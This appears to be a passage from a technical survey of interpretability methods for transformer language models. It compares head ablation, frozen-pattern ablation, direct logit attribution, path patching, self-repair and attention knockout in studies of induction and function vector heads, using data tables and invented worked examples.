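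The heads clearly mattered for copying, but Huang found little evidence that they were specific to it. Removing them lowered the log probability by 0.139 nats more on copying than on addition, and random sets of heads produced at least as large a difference about 8% of the time. In a larger rerun, the difference was 0.056 nats, and random sets matched or exceeded it about 27% of the time. The DistilGPT2 heads did pass this test. The copying task is a textbook case for induction heads, yet three of the five heads are in GPT-2's first layer. An induction head of the usual kind can't be there, because it relies on information from a head in an earlier layer. Removing a head can therefore damage performance on a task even if the head doesn't perform the operation the task was designed to test.

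Removing random heads can strengthen the behaviour being studied. Bajaj and colleagues gave eight models a list of 500 random words followed by a repeat of one of them, and measured the probability each model assigned to the word that had followed it in the list. Removing 100 random heads with low induction scores raised this probability in seven of the eight models. When this happens, the gap between targeted and random removal overstates the harm done by targeted removal. Measuring that harm requires a comparison with the intact model as well.

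The number of random sets limits how low the p-value can be. Huang counts the chosen set along with the random ones, so the minimum with $B$ random sets is $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.001 with 1,000 sets but 0.25 with three. Crosbie and Shutova used three random sets, so their argument has to rely on the size of the gaps.

### Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Those gaps are large. Crosbie and Shutova removed the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and, for comparison, random heads from the same layers. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over passages from MNLI, a dataset of written and spoken English. The tasks used arbitrary labels, such as "Foo" and "Bar". In one task, a string with repeating letters, such as "X H X H", was "Foo", and a random string was "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed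 by a profession was "Bar". A harder version of the word task had four labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ten demonstrations for the two-label tasks and twenty for the four-label one.

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
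| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten heads out of 1,024. Removing them cost 31.6 points on repeated letters, compared with 5.4 for random heads.

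The letter tasks may exaggerate the role of induction heads in learning from demonstrations. In "X H X H", an induction head at the second "X" would attend to the first "H", so these heads could help the model detect repetition within the query. Removing them might impair how the model processes the query as well as how it uses the demonstrations. This can't explain the drop on the word pairs, where nothing in the query repeats and Llama-3-8B still lost 23.1 points on the four-label version.

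Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring the benefit of demonstrations as accuracy with ten demonstrations minus accuracy with none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 63.8% on a task of judging whether sentences are subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On SST-2 the cut was 113%, so the damaged model did worse with demonstrations than without. There were exceptions, including a hate-speech dataset on which removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B did no more harm than removing random ones. A percentage cut can also look dramatic when the original benefit is small.

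All these experiments scored only the allowed labels, so the results concern the choice between labels and not task recognition in the narrower sense.

### Twelve models and the exclusion control

Yin and Steinhardt tested few-shot accuracy with ten demonstrations in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and reached a very different conclusion. At first their results partly agreed with those of Crosbie and Shutova, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. Removing the heads with the highest function vector scores lowered it further still, and the difference was greater in larger models.

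They then checked whether the two rankings shared any top heads. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were related. In most models, the top heads by function vector score ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked in about the same range by function vector score. The two sets overlap more as an experimenter removes more heads.

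To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt used "exclusion". When removing induction heads, they skipped the top 2% of heads by function vector score, and when removing function vector heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then hurt few-shot performance about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function vector heads still caused a large drop. They concluded that function vector heads drive few-shot performance, and that earlier studies had credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that act as both types.

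In Llama 2 7B, exclusion spares only about 20 function vector heads, so removing the top 10% of heads by induction score (about 102) may still remove many that rank just below those 20 by function vector score. This makes the small effect of removing induction heads more convincing, since the removed set probably included some useful function vector heads. But it also weakens the claim that the remaining function vector heads work without induction.

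Exclusion also can't show how the shared heads help. Suppose a head scores high on both measures and few-shot accuracy depends on it. If we skip it in the induction run, we learn that other induction heads matter less, but not whether this head helps by induction, by carrying a description of the task, or both. The function vector score also measures how much a head helps with demonstrated tasks, so skipping the top heads by that score is bound to leave heads that matter less for such tasks.

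### How much the choices explain

Yin and Steinhardt attribute their disagreement with earlier work mainly to how in-context learning is measured. Besides accuracy, they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token, which they call the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function vector heads did. The choice of measure can explain their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, but not with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured accuracy with demonstrations.

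Model size can't explain the difference between the two papers' results either. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less in larger models, but both of Crosbie and Shutova's models were larger than any of the twelve that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

Overlap between the two kinds of head is a better candidate, because Crosbie and Shutova did not control for it. But if Llama-3-8B resembled the twelve models, its top ten induction heads would include at most two top function vector heads. Those heads would have to cause most of a 31.6-point drop, which is possible but would be surprising.

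The tasks probably explain a good part of the conflict. Crosbie and Shutova's clearest results come from tasks with arbitrary labels, where the model has to find similar items in the prompt and reuse their labels, which is quite close to induction. The evaluation tasks that Kapl and colleagues reused from Yin and Steinhardt include translating between English and German, naming people's occupations and naming the countries of national parks. In these tasks, the demonstrations mostly show which question to answer, and the model can supply the answer from training. A head that carries a description of the task would be very useful for this, unlike one that copies an earlier label. The difference is one of degree, because some of the 19 tasks, such as identifying which item goes with which, do use information from the prompt.

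The replacements also differed. Crosbie and Shutova used an average over ordinary English, which contains little about demonstrations, while Yin and Steinhardt used an average over task prompts, which keeps whatever a head does on all of them. Crosbie and Shutova therefore probably removed more from each head. But Yin and Steinhardt got similar results with zeros, which remove everything, so this difference is unlikely to explain much. The most direct test of overlap would be to repeat the word-pair experiment on Llama-3-8B with exclusion. If the four-label score still fell by about 23 points, overlap could not be the explanation.

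### Effects that grow along the text

Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison in models with unusual architectures. A depth-grown model begins training with a few layers and adds more by copying blocks of existing layers. A looped model passes its input through the same block of layers more than once. They trained one of each, along with a standard model of 3 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. All three had an effective depth of 36 layers.

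All three models fitted Yin and Steinhardt's pattern. Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss measure. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the heads, removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard model on both measures. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

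They also removed 9% of the heads and measured how the damage changed along texts of 4,096 tokens. After the first few tokens, removing function vector heads initially did more harm than removing induction heads, but the harm soon levelled off. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing and eventually became the larger of the two in the grown and looped models. In the standard model, function vector heads remained more important throughout. The growth makes sense if induction heads copy from earlier text, because a longer text offers more to copy.

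This result also makes the token-loss measure easier to interpret. If removing some heads raises the prediction error by $\delta_{50}$ at the 50th token and by $\delta_{500}$ at the 500th, the token-loss difference changes by

$$\Delta S = \delta_{50}-\delta_{500}$$

Suppose removing function vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at both positions, and removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 at the first position and 0.15 at the second. Removing function vector heads then leaves the token-loss difference unchanged, while removing induction heads lowers it by 0.10, even though removing function vector heads does more harm at both positions. A small change in the token-loss difference therefore means that the heads are about equally important at both positions, and they may still matter a lot for predicting text.

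### What whole-head ablation leaves mixed together

A large drop in performance, well beyond the drop from removing random heads, shows that the model depends on the removed heads when their outputs are replaced in that particular way. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiment, Llama-3-8B's performance depended on something in ten heads' outputs that was missing from their averages on ordinary English. The drop doesn't show whether those outputs affected the logits directly or through later heads and layers. Crosbie and Shutova then blocked particular attention patterns in these heads, which narrows down which positions the heads must attend to but doesn't separate these two routes.

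A small drop is harder to interpret because another head may carry the same information, later layers may compensate for the loss, or performance may already be too close to its floor or ceiling to show a larger change. For example, Yin and Steinhardt found that a model can do reasonably well without its induction heads as long as it keeps its top function vector heads.

Recording both the TR ratio and the accuracy among in-set answers would show which of the two abilities the ablation had impaired, but not whether the head had supported that ability directly or through later heads and layers.

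## Separating a head's direct effect from its effect through later layers

To find out how a head affects the answer, researchers can run the model twice on the same prompt. They first record an unmodified run. In the second run, they remove the head but hold part of the later computation at its recorded values, so the removal can change the answer only through the routes they leave open. They then compare the result with an ordinary ablation, in which the model recomputes everything after the head.

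### Freezing the attention of later heads

Olsson and colleagues describe two ways to remove a head. In full ablation, they replace its output with zeros and let the rest of the model respond. In pattern-preserving ablation, they keep the attention weights of the intact model:

1. Run the model on a text and save the attention weights of every head at every token.
2. Run the same text again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and overwrite the attention weights of all the other heads with the saved ones.
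3. Compare the predictions with those of the intact model.

In the second run, later heads attend to the same tokens as before, but the information they copy from those tokens can change. The MLPs also recompute their outputs.

In an invented example based on the film prompt, the margin is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". Head A adds 0.5 to the margin directly and also influences where a later head, B, attends. B divides its attention between a "positive" label and a "negative" one, and adds $2(2w-1)$ to the margin, where $w$ is its attention weight on the "positive" label. A's output raises $w$ from 0.5 to 0.8.

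| Run | A adds | B's attention to "positive" | B adds | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| A removed, everything recomputes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A removed, attention frozen | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Full ablation of A reduces performance by 1.7 and frozen-pattern ablation reduces it by 0.5, so 1.2 of A's effect passed through B's attention. We need both runs because A would look like a minor head from the frozen run alone, and full ablation doesn't show that most of A's effect depends on B.

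The frozen-pattern cost equals A's direct effect here only because A has no other route to the answer. Suppose that an MLP also responds to A's output by adding another 0.3 to the margin. Freezing attention doesn't block that route, so a third variant is needed:

| What the second run holds at its recorded values | What the cost includes | Cost with the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | total effect | 2.0 |
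| later attention weights | direct effect, plus changes in what later heads copy and what MLPs compute | 0.8 |
| the outputs of all later heads and MLPs | direct effect only | 0.5 |

The downstream effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, or 1.5 in this case. "Two-stage ablation" can refer to either frozen variant, so it matters what a particular study holds fixed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) follows the same two steps as Olsson and colleagues, freezing only attention weights, and reports that full ablation gave similar results. The choice between the two methods therefore seems to have mattered little for the question it studied, but they can give very different results when a head works mainly by directing another head's attention, as in the invented case.

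Two checks catch most mistakes in the code. If we freeze the attention weights and remove nothing, the second run should reproduce the intact predictions exactly. And if the answer has several tokens, both runs must receive the same tokens. Otherwise the ablated model may generate a different first token, and the saved attention weights will no longer match the text it is processing.

### Olsson and colleagues' ablations

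Olsson and colleagues removed heads from two series of small models with one to six layers. One series had only attention heads and the other also had MLPs. They removed one head at a time, at many points during training, and measured the effect on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each. Their main comparison of models uses only results from the frozen-pattern version, and they describe full ablation to explain the difference. They did no ablations on their larger models, which had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They estimate that the compute needed to remove every head in turn grows with the 1.33rd power of model size, so a model twice as large needs about 2.5 times as much.

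Olsson and colleagues define in-context learning broadly, as better prediction later in a text. In their attention-only models, almost all of it appeared to come from induction heads, and removing most of the other heads increased it. They suggest that some tokens can be predicted from either ordinary knowledge of language or the earlier text, so when ablation damages the first ability, the second can contribute more. In the small models with MLPs, they take the ablations to show that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only to suggest that these heads are its main source. One induction head in the six-layer model reduced in-context learning.

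They are more confident about the attention-only models because freezing the attention weights makes those models almost linear. With fixed weights, a head only multiplies vectors by matrices and adds them up. Let $A$ and $B$ stand for the linear maps that two heads in successive layers apply to the prompt's embeddings $e$. The final residual streams are then

$$h=(I+B)(I+A)e=e+Ae+Be+BAe$$

The term $Ae$ is what A writes directly, and $BAe$ is the part of A's output that B copies. Removing A subtracts exactly these two terms. The term $e$ at each position depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning has to come from the terms with heads in them. The final normalisation is the only nonlinear step left. With an MLP, the output is no longer a simple sum of these terms. Removing a head could shift the typical input to the MLP's neurons enough to disrupt them, even if the head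 plays no meaningful role in the task.

Freezing attention patterns can also hide the importance of earlier heads. If we ablate the earlier head that an induction head relies on but freeze attention patterns, the induction head still attends to the right token and copies it. The earlier head then seems unimportant, although full ablation would show that the induction head can't work without it. So the frozen-pattern results are consistent with induction heads delivering the information to the output, but they can't show that in-context learning needs no other heads.

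*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) isolates induction heads by replacing a head's output with an average at only the last token of a repeated random sequence. This leaves intact the information that earlier heads have already stored at earlier tokens, so those heads aren't mistaken for induction heads. The method takes a single altered run, but it doesn't isolate the direct effect, because later heads and MLPs at the last token can still respond to the change.

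### Direct logit attribution

If we hold every later component fixed, we don't need a second run at all. The direct effect is a calculation on the recorded one. Removing a head subtracts its output from the final residual stream at the last token, and the margin changes by the corresponding amount:

$$\text{direct effect}=\frac{(u_{\text{positive}}-u_{\text{negative}})\cdot(a-\tilde a)}{s}$$

Here $a$ is the head's output, $\tilde a$ is its replacement and $s$ is the scaling factor of the final normalisation, whose learned weights can be folded into the unembedding vectors. If the replacement is zero, the expression is the head's direct logit attribution. If the replacement is the head's mean output, the expression is the attribution of the head's output minus that of its mean output.

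Removing a head changes the scaling factor $s$, so the measured direct effect depends on whether $s$ is held fixed. Suppose the final vector gives a margin of 6 before normalisation, and the head contributes 2 of that. If $s$ is 2, the actual margin is 3. If we keep $s$ at 2, removing the head leaves a margin of $4/2=2$, so the direct effect is 1. But removing the head may also shorten the final vector, so that $s$ falls to 1.6. The margin is then $4/1.6=2.5$, a fall of only 0.5. The change in $s$ has offset half of the loss, without any other head or MLP changing its output.

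*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) keeps the intact run's scaling factor, as is usual, but also reports the effect of the change in scale separately. This seems the cleanest treatment because it still accounts for the margin the model produces. When the outcome is a single logit instead of a margin, one should also subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, as Olsson and colleagues do, because only differences between logits matter.

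Direct logit attribution misses heads whose output needs further processing by later layers. Olsson and colleagues found a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that attends to the matching word when the same sentence appears in another language. Its direct contribution did not always raise the logit of the right translation, and they guess that later layers process its output further. The method also reveals little about the first layers of most models. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, scored each head and MLP of Llama-3.1-8B by how often its direct contribution alone would pick the right definition of a medical term. The best scores were in layers 17 to 31, and components in the lower layers had almost no accuracy on their own. Keng and Sun note that their method leaves out a component's influence on later layers, so the lower layers may still have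 supplied much of the information the later ones used.

Ablation can test whether a head with little direct effect still acts through later layers. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studied small models that continue numerical sequences and found that every first-layer head had a direct contribution near zero. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages raised the model's mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so later layers needed little input-specific information from these heads. Those layers may still have relied on a constant that the heads always write, since an average preserves it.

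### Path patching

Freezing attention cuts off many routes at once, while path patching tests a particular route, such as the one from A to B. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) distinguishes interventions by how much they replace. Node patching changes a component's output for every later component that reads it, as whole-head ablation does. Edge patching changes that output for only one of those later components. A finer version treats each complete path from the model's input to its output separately.

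Edge patching is possible because the receiver reads a sum. We can change one term in the copy of the residual stream that B reads, and leave the stream itself alone:

$$x_B'=x_B-a+a'$$

To measure how head A directly affects a later component B, we replace A's contribution to B's input, which gives $x_B' = x_B - a + a'$. Here $x_B$ is B's recorded input, $a$ is A's recorded output and $a'$ is a replacement, often A's output on a different prompt. We keep the components between A and B at their recorded values so that they don't carry the change in A to B indirectly. We then recompute B from $x_B'$ and put its new output in the stream. We let later components respond if we want to measure everything that follows from B's change, or hold them fixed if we want only what B writes directly to the logits.

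In the invented case with only A and B, we remove A's output only from B's input. B's attention to "positive" falls to 0.5 and B adds nothing, but A still adds its 0.5. The margin therefore falls by 1.2 to 0.5, and this drop equals the difference between full and frozen-pattern ablation. We could also start from the run without A and give B the input it would have had with A, which raises the margin by 1.2.

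Testing every complete path is rarely practical. If a signal can pass through or bypass each of 20 components in a row, there are $2^{20}$ paths, or about a million. A coarser experiment can still be informative. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* tests two-layer models on prompts with four demonstrations, in which the answer is always the first symbol of a five-symbol string or always the last. Swapping the demonstrations' labels to the other rule brought accuracy under the original rule from at least 98% to at most 4%. The experimenters then restored one input in the second layer at a time from the original run, and measured

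$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{patched}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{swapped}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{swapped}}}$$

A value of 0 means that restoring the input did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the original answers. In models that had seen equal shares of the two tasks throughout training, restoring the input that the second layer's heads use to compute their keys recovered both tasks completely, while restoring the MLP's input recovered neither. In models that had seen mostly "last symbol" examples at first, "first symbol" depended mainly on the keys and "last symbol" mainly on the MLP.

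The simpler methods gave consistent but less detailed results. In the second group of models, replacing the second layer's attention output with its average left accuracy at 99.1% on "last symbol" and 2.06% on "first symbol". Direct logit attribution also indicated that the MLP plays a large role in "last symbol". Neither result could show that the rule reached the attention heads through their keys. However, the restored input contains everything that earlier components wrote, so the restoration experiment identifies where the information arrives but not which earlier head sent it.

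### Self-repair

A head's total effect can be smaller than its direct effect. When researchers remove a component, later ones often change in ways that restore part of the lost logit. This is called self-repair. Despite the name, the evidence can be explained without assuming that the model detects the damage.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction, then compared it with the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts. If later layers did nothing with the layer's output, the two measurements should roughly agree, apart from what the replacement itself adds. They found that some later attention layers contributed more after an ablation, an effect known as self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), call Rushing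 and Nanda's 2024 study the most systematic on the subject. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attributed part of it to the final normalisation, and also found neurons in late MLPs that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated.

Gupta and colleagues have since split self-repair into parts that add up exactly. Their prompts were of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Retrieval heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. With the margin now defined as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", they write

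$$H=D-R-B-N$$

where $H$ is the fall in the margin and $D$ is the direct contribution of the heads they removed. $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads set off 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

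Repair can fully cancel the damage. Gupta and colleagues removed enough retrieval heads from Pythia models to reduce the direct contribution by 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, the margin rose by about 0.05 logits, so measuring only the total effect would lead an experimenter to conclude that these heads did nothing. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the margin fell by about 0.38 logits. One reason for the difference is that copy suppression reduced the margin by 1.1 logits in the intact smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model had much more suppression to lose. The OPT family showed the same trend with size.

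Gupta and colleagues tested whether the other heads' responses mattered by holding selected responding heads at their intact outputs while damaging the retrieval heads. The responses protected the answer at every model size. The net figure $B$ can hide large changes because an increase in one head can cancel a decrease in another.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation of this kind is already present in the intact model. On their account, some components constantly push against a signal, in proportion to its strength, and removing the signal removes the push. A single ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on after damage, so they varied the damage gradually. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, and four models that had to judge them. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict, and set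 these neurons to values between their normal activation ($\lambda=1$) and their activation on the opposite statement ($\lambda=-1$). At each setting they measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later neuron or similar direction $r$, and fitted a line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

If a backup switches on, its response would stay flat until the damage reached some level, whereas a constant opposing push would give a straight line with a negative slope $\gamma_r$. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 later directions, and negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted at $\lambda=1$, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ with a median error within 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2 small, on the name task that Gupta and colleagues used, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed a line with a negative slope.

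This is fairly strong evidence against a sudden switch, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves could also fit. They chose the directions because they were linked to words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of negative to positive slopes is weak evidence about models in general. The reduction in copy suppression that Gupta and colleagues measured fits the account well. Their other term, $B$, could contain many more such opposing components, since it pools everything else in the model. In both studies, normalisation is a small part of self-repair. It explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

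None of this work used prompts with demonstrations. One task involves retrieving a name and the other judging a statement without examples, so the size of self-repair in few-shot classification could be quite different. Still, self-repair could make a large downstream effect look small. In the invented case, suppose a late head normally subtracts 1.2 from the margin and stops doing so when A is ablated. The intact margin is then 0.5, and full ablation reduces it to 0. A's total and direct effects are both 0.5, so its measured downstream effect is zero, even though A contributes 1.2 through B, because self-repair cancels that contribution. Cutting only the route from A to B, with the late head held at its recorded output, would measure this 1.2 contribution.

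### Why the effects of separate routes need not add up

The subtraction of 0.5 from 1.7 worked because A changed only one thing about B. Suppose instead that A changes both how much attention B pays to a token and how much B copies from it. With A present, B's attention weight is 0.8 and the copied vector would add 2 to the margin at full weight, so B adds 1.6. Without A, the weight is 0.5 and the vector would add 1, so B adds 0.5. (A has no direct effect in this version.)

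| What B loses | B adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A's effect on attention only | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A's effect on the copied vector only | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| both | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1.1 |

The separate effects add up to 1.4, but the total effect is 1.1. Subtracting the effect in the frozen-pattern run (the second row) from the total gives 0.3 for the attention route, although cutting that route in the intact model has an effect of 0.6. Both numbers are correct, because correct attention contributes 0.3 when the copied vector is already damaged and 0.6 when it is intact. We can detect such an interaction by measuring a route's effect twice, once by cutting the route in the intact run and once by restoring it in the ablated run. If the two results differ, a single number can't describe the route's effect.

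The effects of removing different heads can fail to add up even in a linear model. In the expansion above, removing A subtracts $Ae+BAe$ and removing B subtracts $Be+BAe$, so adding the two effects counts $BAe$ twice. With redundancy, the sum is instead too small, because removing two interchangeable heads together has a larger effect than the separate removals suggest. Olsson and colleagues point out that an MLP may rely on two heads in this way. Ahmad and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the models with two main neurons. At low doses, altering both neurons together changed later directions by more than the sum of altering each alone. They attribute this to the signal that the untouched neuron still carried.

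### Combinations the model never produces

Freezing part of a model can create combinations of activations that may never occur in normal use. In the frozen-pattern run, 80% of B's attention is still on "positive" because of information from A, even though A's output has been removed. A later MLP therefore receives B's usual output without A's output, which normally accompanies it. The MLP's response may depend on this mismatch as well as on the missing information.

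Replacing the head's output with zeros adds to the problem. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that this can disturb later components even when the head is irrelevant to the task. Ahmad and colleagues also found that responses were linear only within the range of natural activations, and levelled off when they pushed the main neurons beyond the values for the opposite statement.

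The risk is greatest when we freeze only part of the later computation. Full ablation can also produce unfamiliar states, but every later component then responds to the same damaged stream. When we freeze all later outputs, only the final normalisation and the unembedding process the damaged stream, so the direct effect is quite safe from this problem. A frozen-pattern result, however, depends on how the MLPs and later heads process a mixture of two runs. Replacing the head's output with its output on a similar prompt makes the mixture less extreme, but the saved attention weights still come from a run with the original output.

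## Separating where a head looks from what it copies

Freezing the attention of later heads shows how much of a head's effect comes from changing where they attend. Researchers can similarly replace either a single head's attention weights or the vectors it copies, while holding the other fixed.

### One head and two labels

In an invented example, a head at the final colon of the film prompt puts an attention weight of 0.6 on a "positive" label and 0.2 on a "negative" one. It copies each label, adding that label's weight to its logit. The remaining 0.2 goes to the first token of the prompt, which adds nothing to either logit.

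| Intervention | "positive" | "negative" | Total | Lead of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| block attention to "positive" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| equalise attention to the labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| swap the labels' values | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| swap the labels' keys | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| swap both keys and values | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
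| remove the whole head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is the head's support for the labels against all other tokens, which is its direct contribution to task recognition in the narrower sense of Yang and colleagues. The lead is the head's contribution to task learning. Equalising the attention removes the lead but keeps the total, while removing the whole head removes both. An experiment that scored only the two labels couldn't distinguish these two interventions, because the lead is zero in each.

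Swapping the values gives the same output as swapping the keys. Swapping the values applies the weight of 0.6 to the vector for the other label, while swapping the keys exchanges the two weights and leaves the vectors in place. Swapping both restores the original output, so a patch that moves keys and values together can hide two large effects that cancel.

### Blocking a connection, and what happens to the freed attention

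Attention knockout, the bluntest of these interventions, stops one token from attending to another. The experimenter sets the score for that connection to minus infinity (in practice, a very large negative number) before the softmax, so its weight becomes zero. The softmax then scales up the remaining weights so that they still add up to one. In the example, blocking "positive" raises the weights on "negative" and the first token from 0.2 to 0.5 each. The head now supports "negative" more than twice as strongly as before, even though the experimenter didn't change the score for that connection.

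Deleting the weight after the softmax avoids this. The head then adds nothing to "positive" and still adds 0.2 to "negative", so the lead falls from 0.4 to −0.2 instead of −0.5. A third of the knockout's effect on the lead therefore comes from renormalisation. To see when this matters, let the blocked tokens hold a share $\beta$ of the attention, and let $z_B$ and $z_R$ be the average vectors that the head copies from the blocked and the remaining tokens:

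$$\text{intact}=\beta z_B+(1-\beta)z_R,\qquad \text{deleted}=(1-\beta)z_R,\qquad \text{renormalised}=z_R$$

Deletion changes the output by $-\beta z_B$, and knockout with renormalisation changes it by $\beta(z_R-z_B)$. Renormalising therefore nearly cancels the effect of deletion when the remaining tokens carry much the same vector as the blocked ones, but increases it when they carry the opposite label.

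Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, compared the two procedures on ordinary text. They kept only the highest-weighted tokens at every head and measured how many a model needed to predict nearly as well as before. Renormalising the kept weights could substantially reduce that number. So part of the harm from deleting attention comes from shrinking the head's output rather than from losing the information in the deleted tokens.

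The freed attention must also go to other tokens, often to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives the attention a head does not place on the rest. In the example the sink contributes nothing, but real sinks can affect the output. When Gao and Gao replaced the first token's value with the one from another prompt, the correct label's lead fell by 1.50 nats.

Information can also get around a blocked connection, so *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks connections in every head, either in windows of four consecutive layers or in all layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) blocks the last two layers for the same reason. Because a knockout changes the model's computation as well as its access to information, *Deneb-Vritra* also calls for controls that block other kinds of connection in the same layers.

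### Blocking the induction pattern

Crosbie and Shutova applied attention knockout to the heads with the highest induction scores, the same heads they had removed entirely. They stopped each token from attending to tokens that directly followed earlier tokens of its own category. For example, the final colon could no longer attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. In the word-pair tasks, a fruit could not attend to the animals that followed earlier fruits. In the letter tasks, they blocked only the connections to labels, newlines and colons.

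The table compares the points of accuracy lost by removing the heads with those lost by blocking only this pattern. The results are for ten demonstrations on the two-label tasks and twenty on the four-label one.

| Model and task | 1%, removed | 1%, blocked | 3%, removed | 3%, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 31.6 | 26.0 | 39.8 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 3.2 | 2.1 | 30.0 | 17.2 |
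| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 23.1 | 18.5 | 37.5 | 33.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 14.7 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 26.9 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 5.6 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 12.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 9.4 | 11.9 | 36.0 | 39.9 |

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern usually caused most of the performance loss that removing the heads caused. Most of what these heads contribute to the tasks therefore depends on attention to a small set of positions, which would be hard to explain if they mainly used other tokens.

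In all 24 of Crosbie and Shutova's comparisons on InternLM2-20B, blocking did more harm than removal. They take this as a sign that the heads depend on their particular attention pattern. Renormalisation could also explain the extra harm. A removed head writes its average output, while a blocked head still copies from the tokens it can see, which may cause errors in later layers. In the example, removal reduces the lead to zero and blocking makes it negative. Repeating the experiment with weights deleted after the softmax would show how much of the extra harm comes from renormalisation. Blocking an equal number of other connections in the same heads would also help, since the main comparison was with removing heads.

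The knockout doesn't separate support for the labels from the preference among them, because it removes the source of both. It stops the final colon from attending to any earlier label in these heads, whether right or wrong. As in the removal experiments, accuracy reflects only the loss of preference. Crosbie and Shutova ran the knockout only on these artificial tasks.

### Changing the weights or the values

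Instead of forbidding a connection, researchers can give the head a new set of attention weights and leave its values alone. Using the notation from the start, the output becomes

$$\tilde a_i=\sum_j p_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

where the substituted weights $p_{ij}$ are non-negative and add up to one. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) uses this substitution to train models in which some heads have a fixed pattern. Such a head still responds to its input through the values, but it can no longer decide where to attend.

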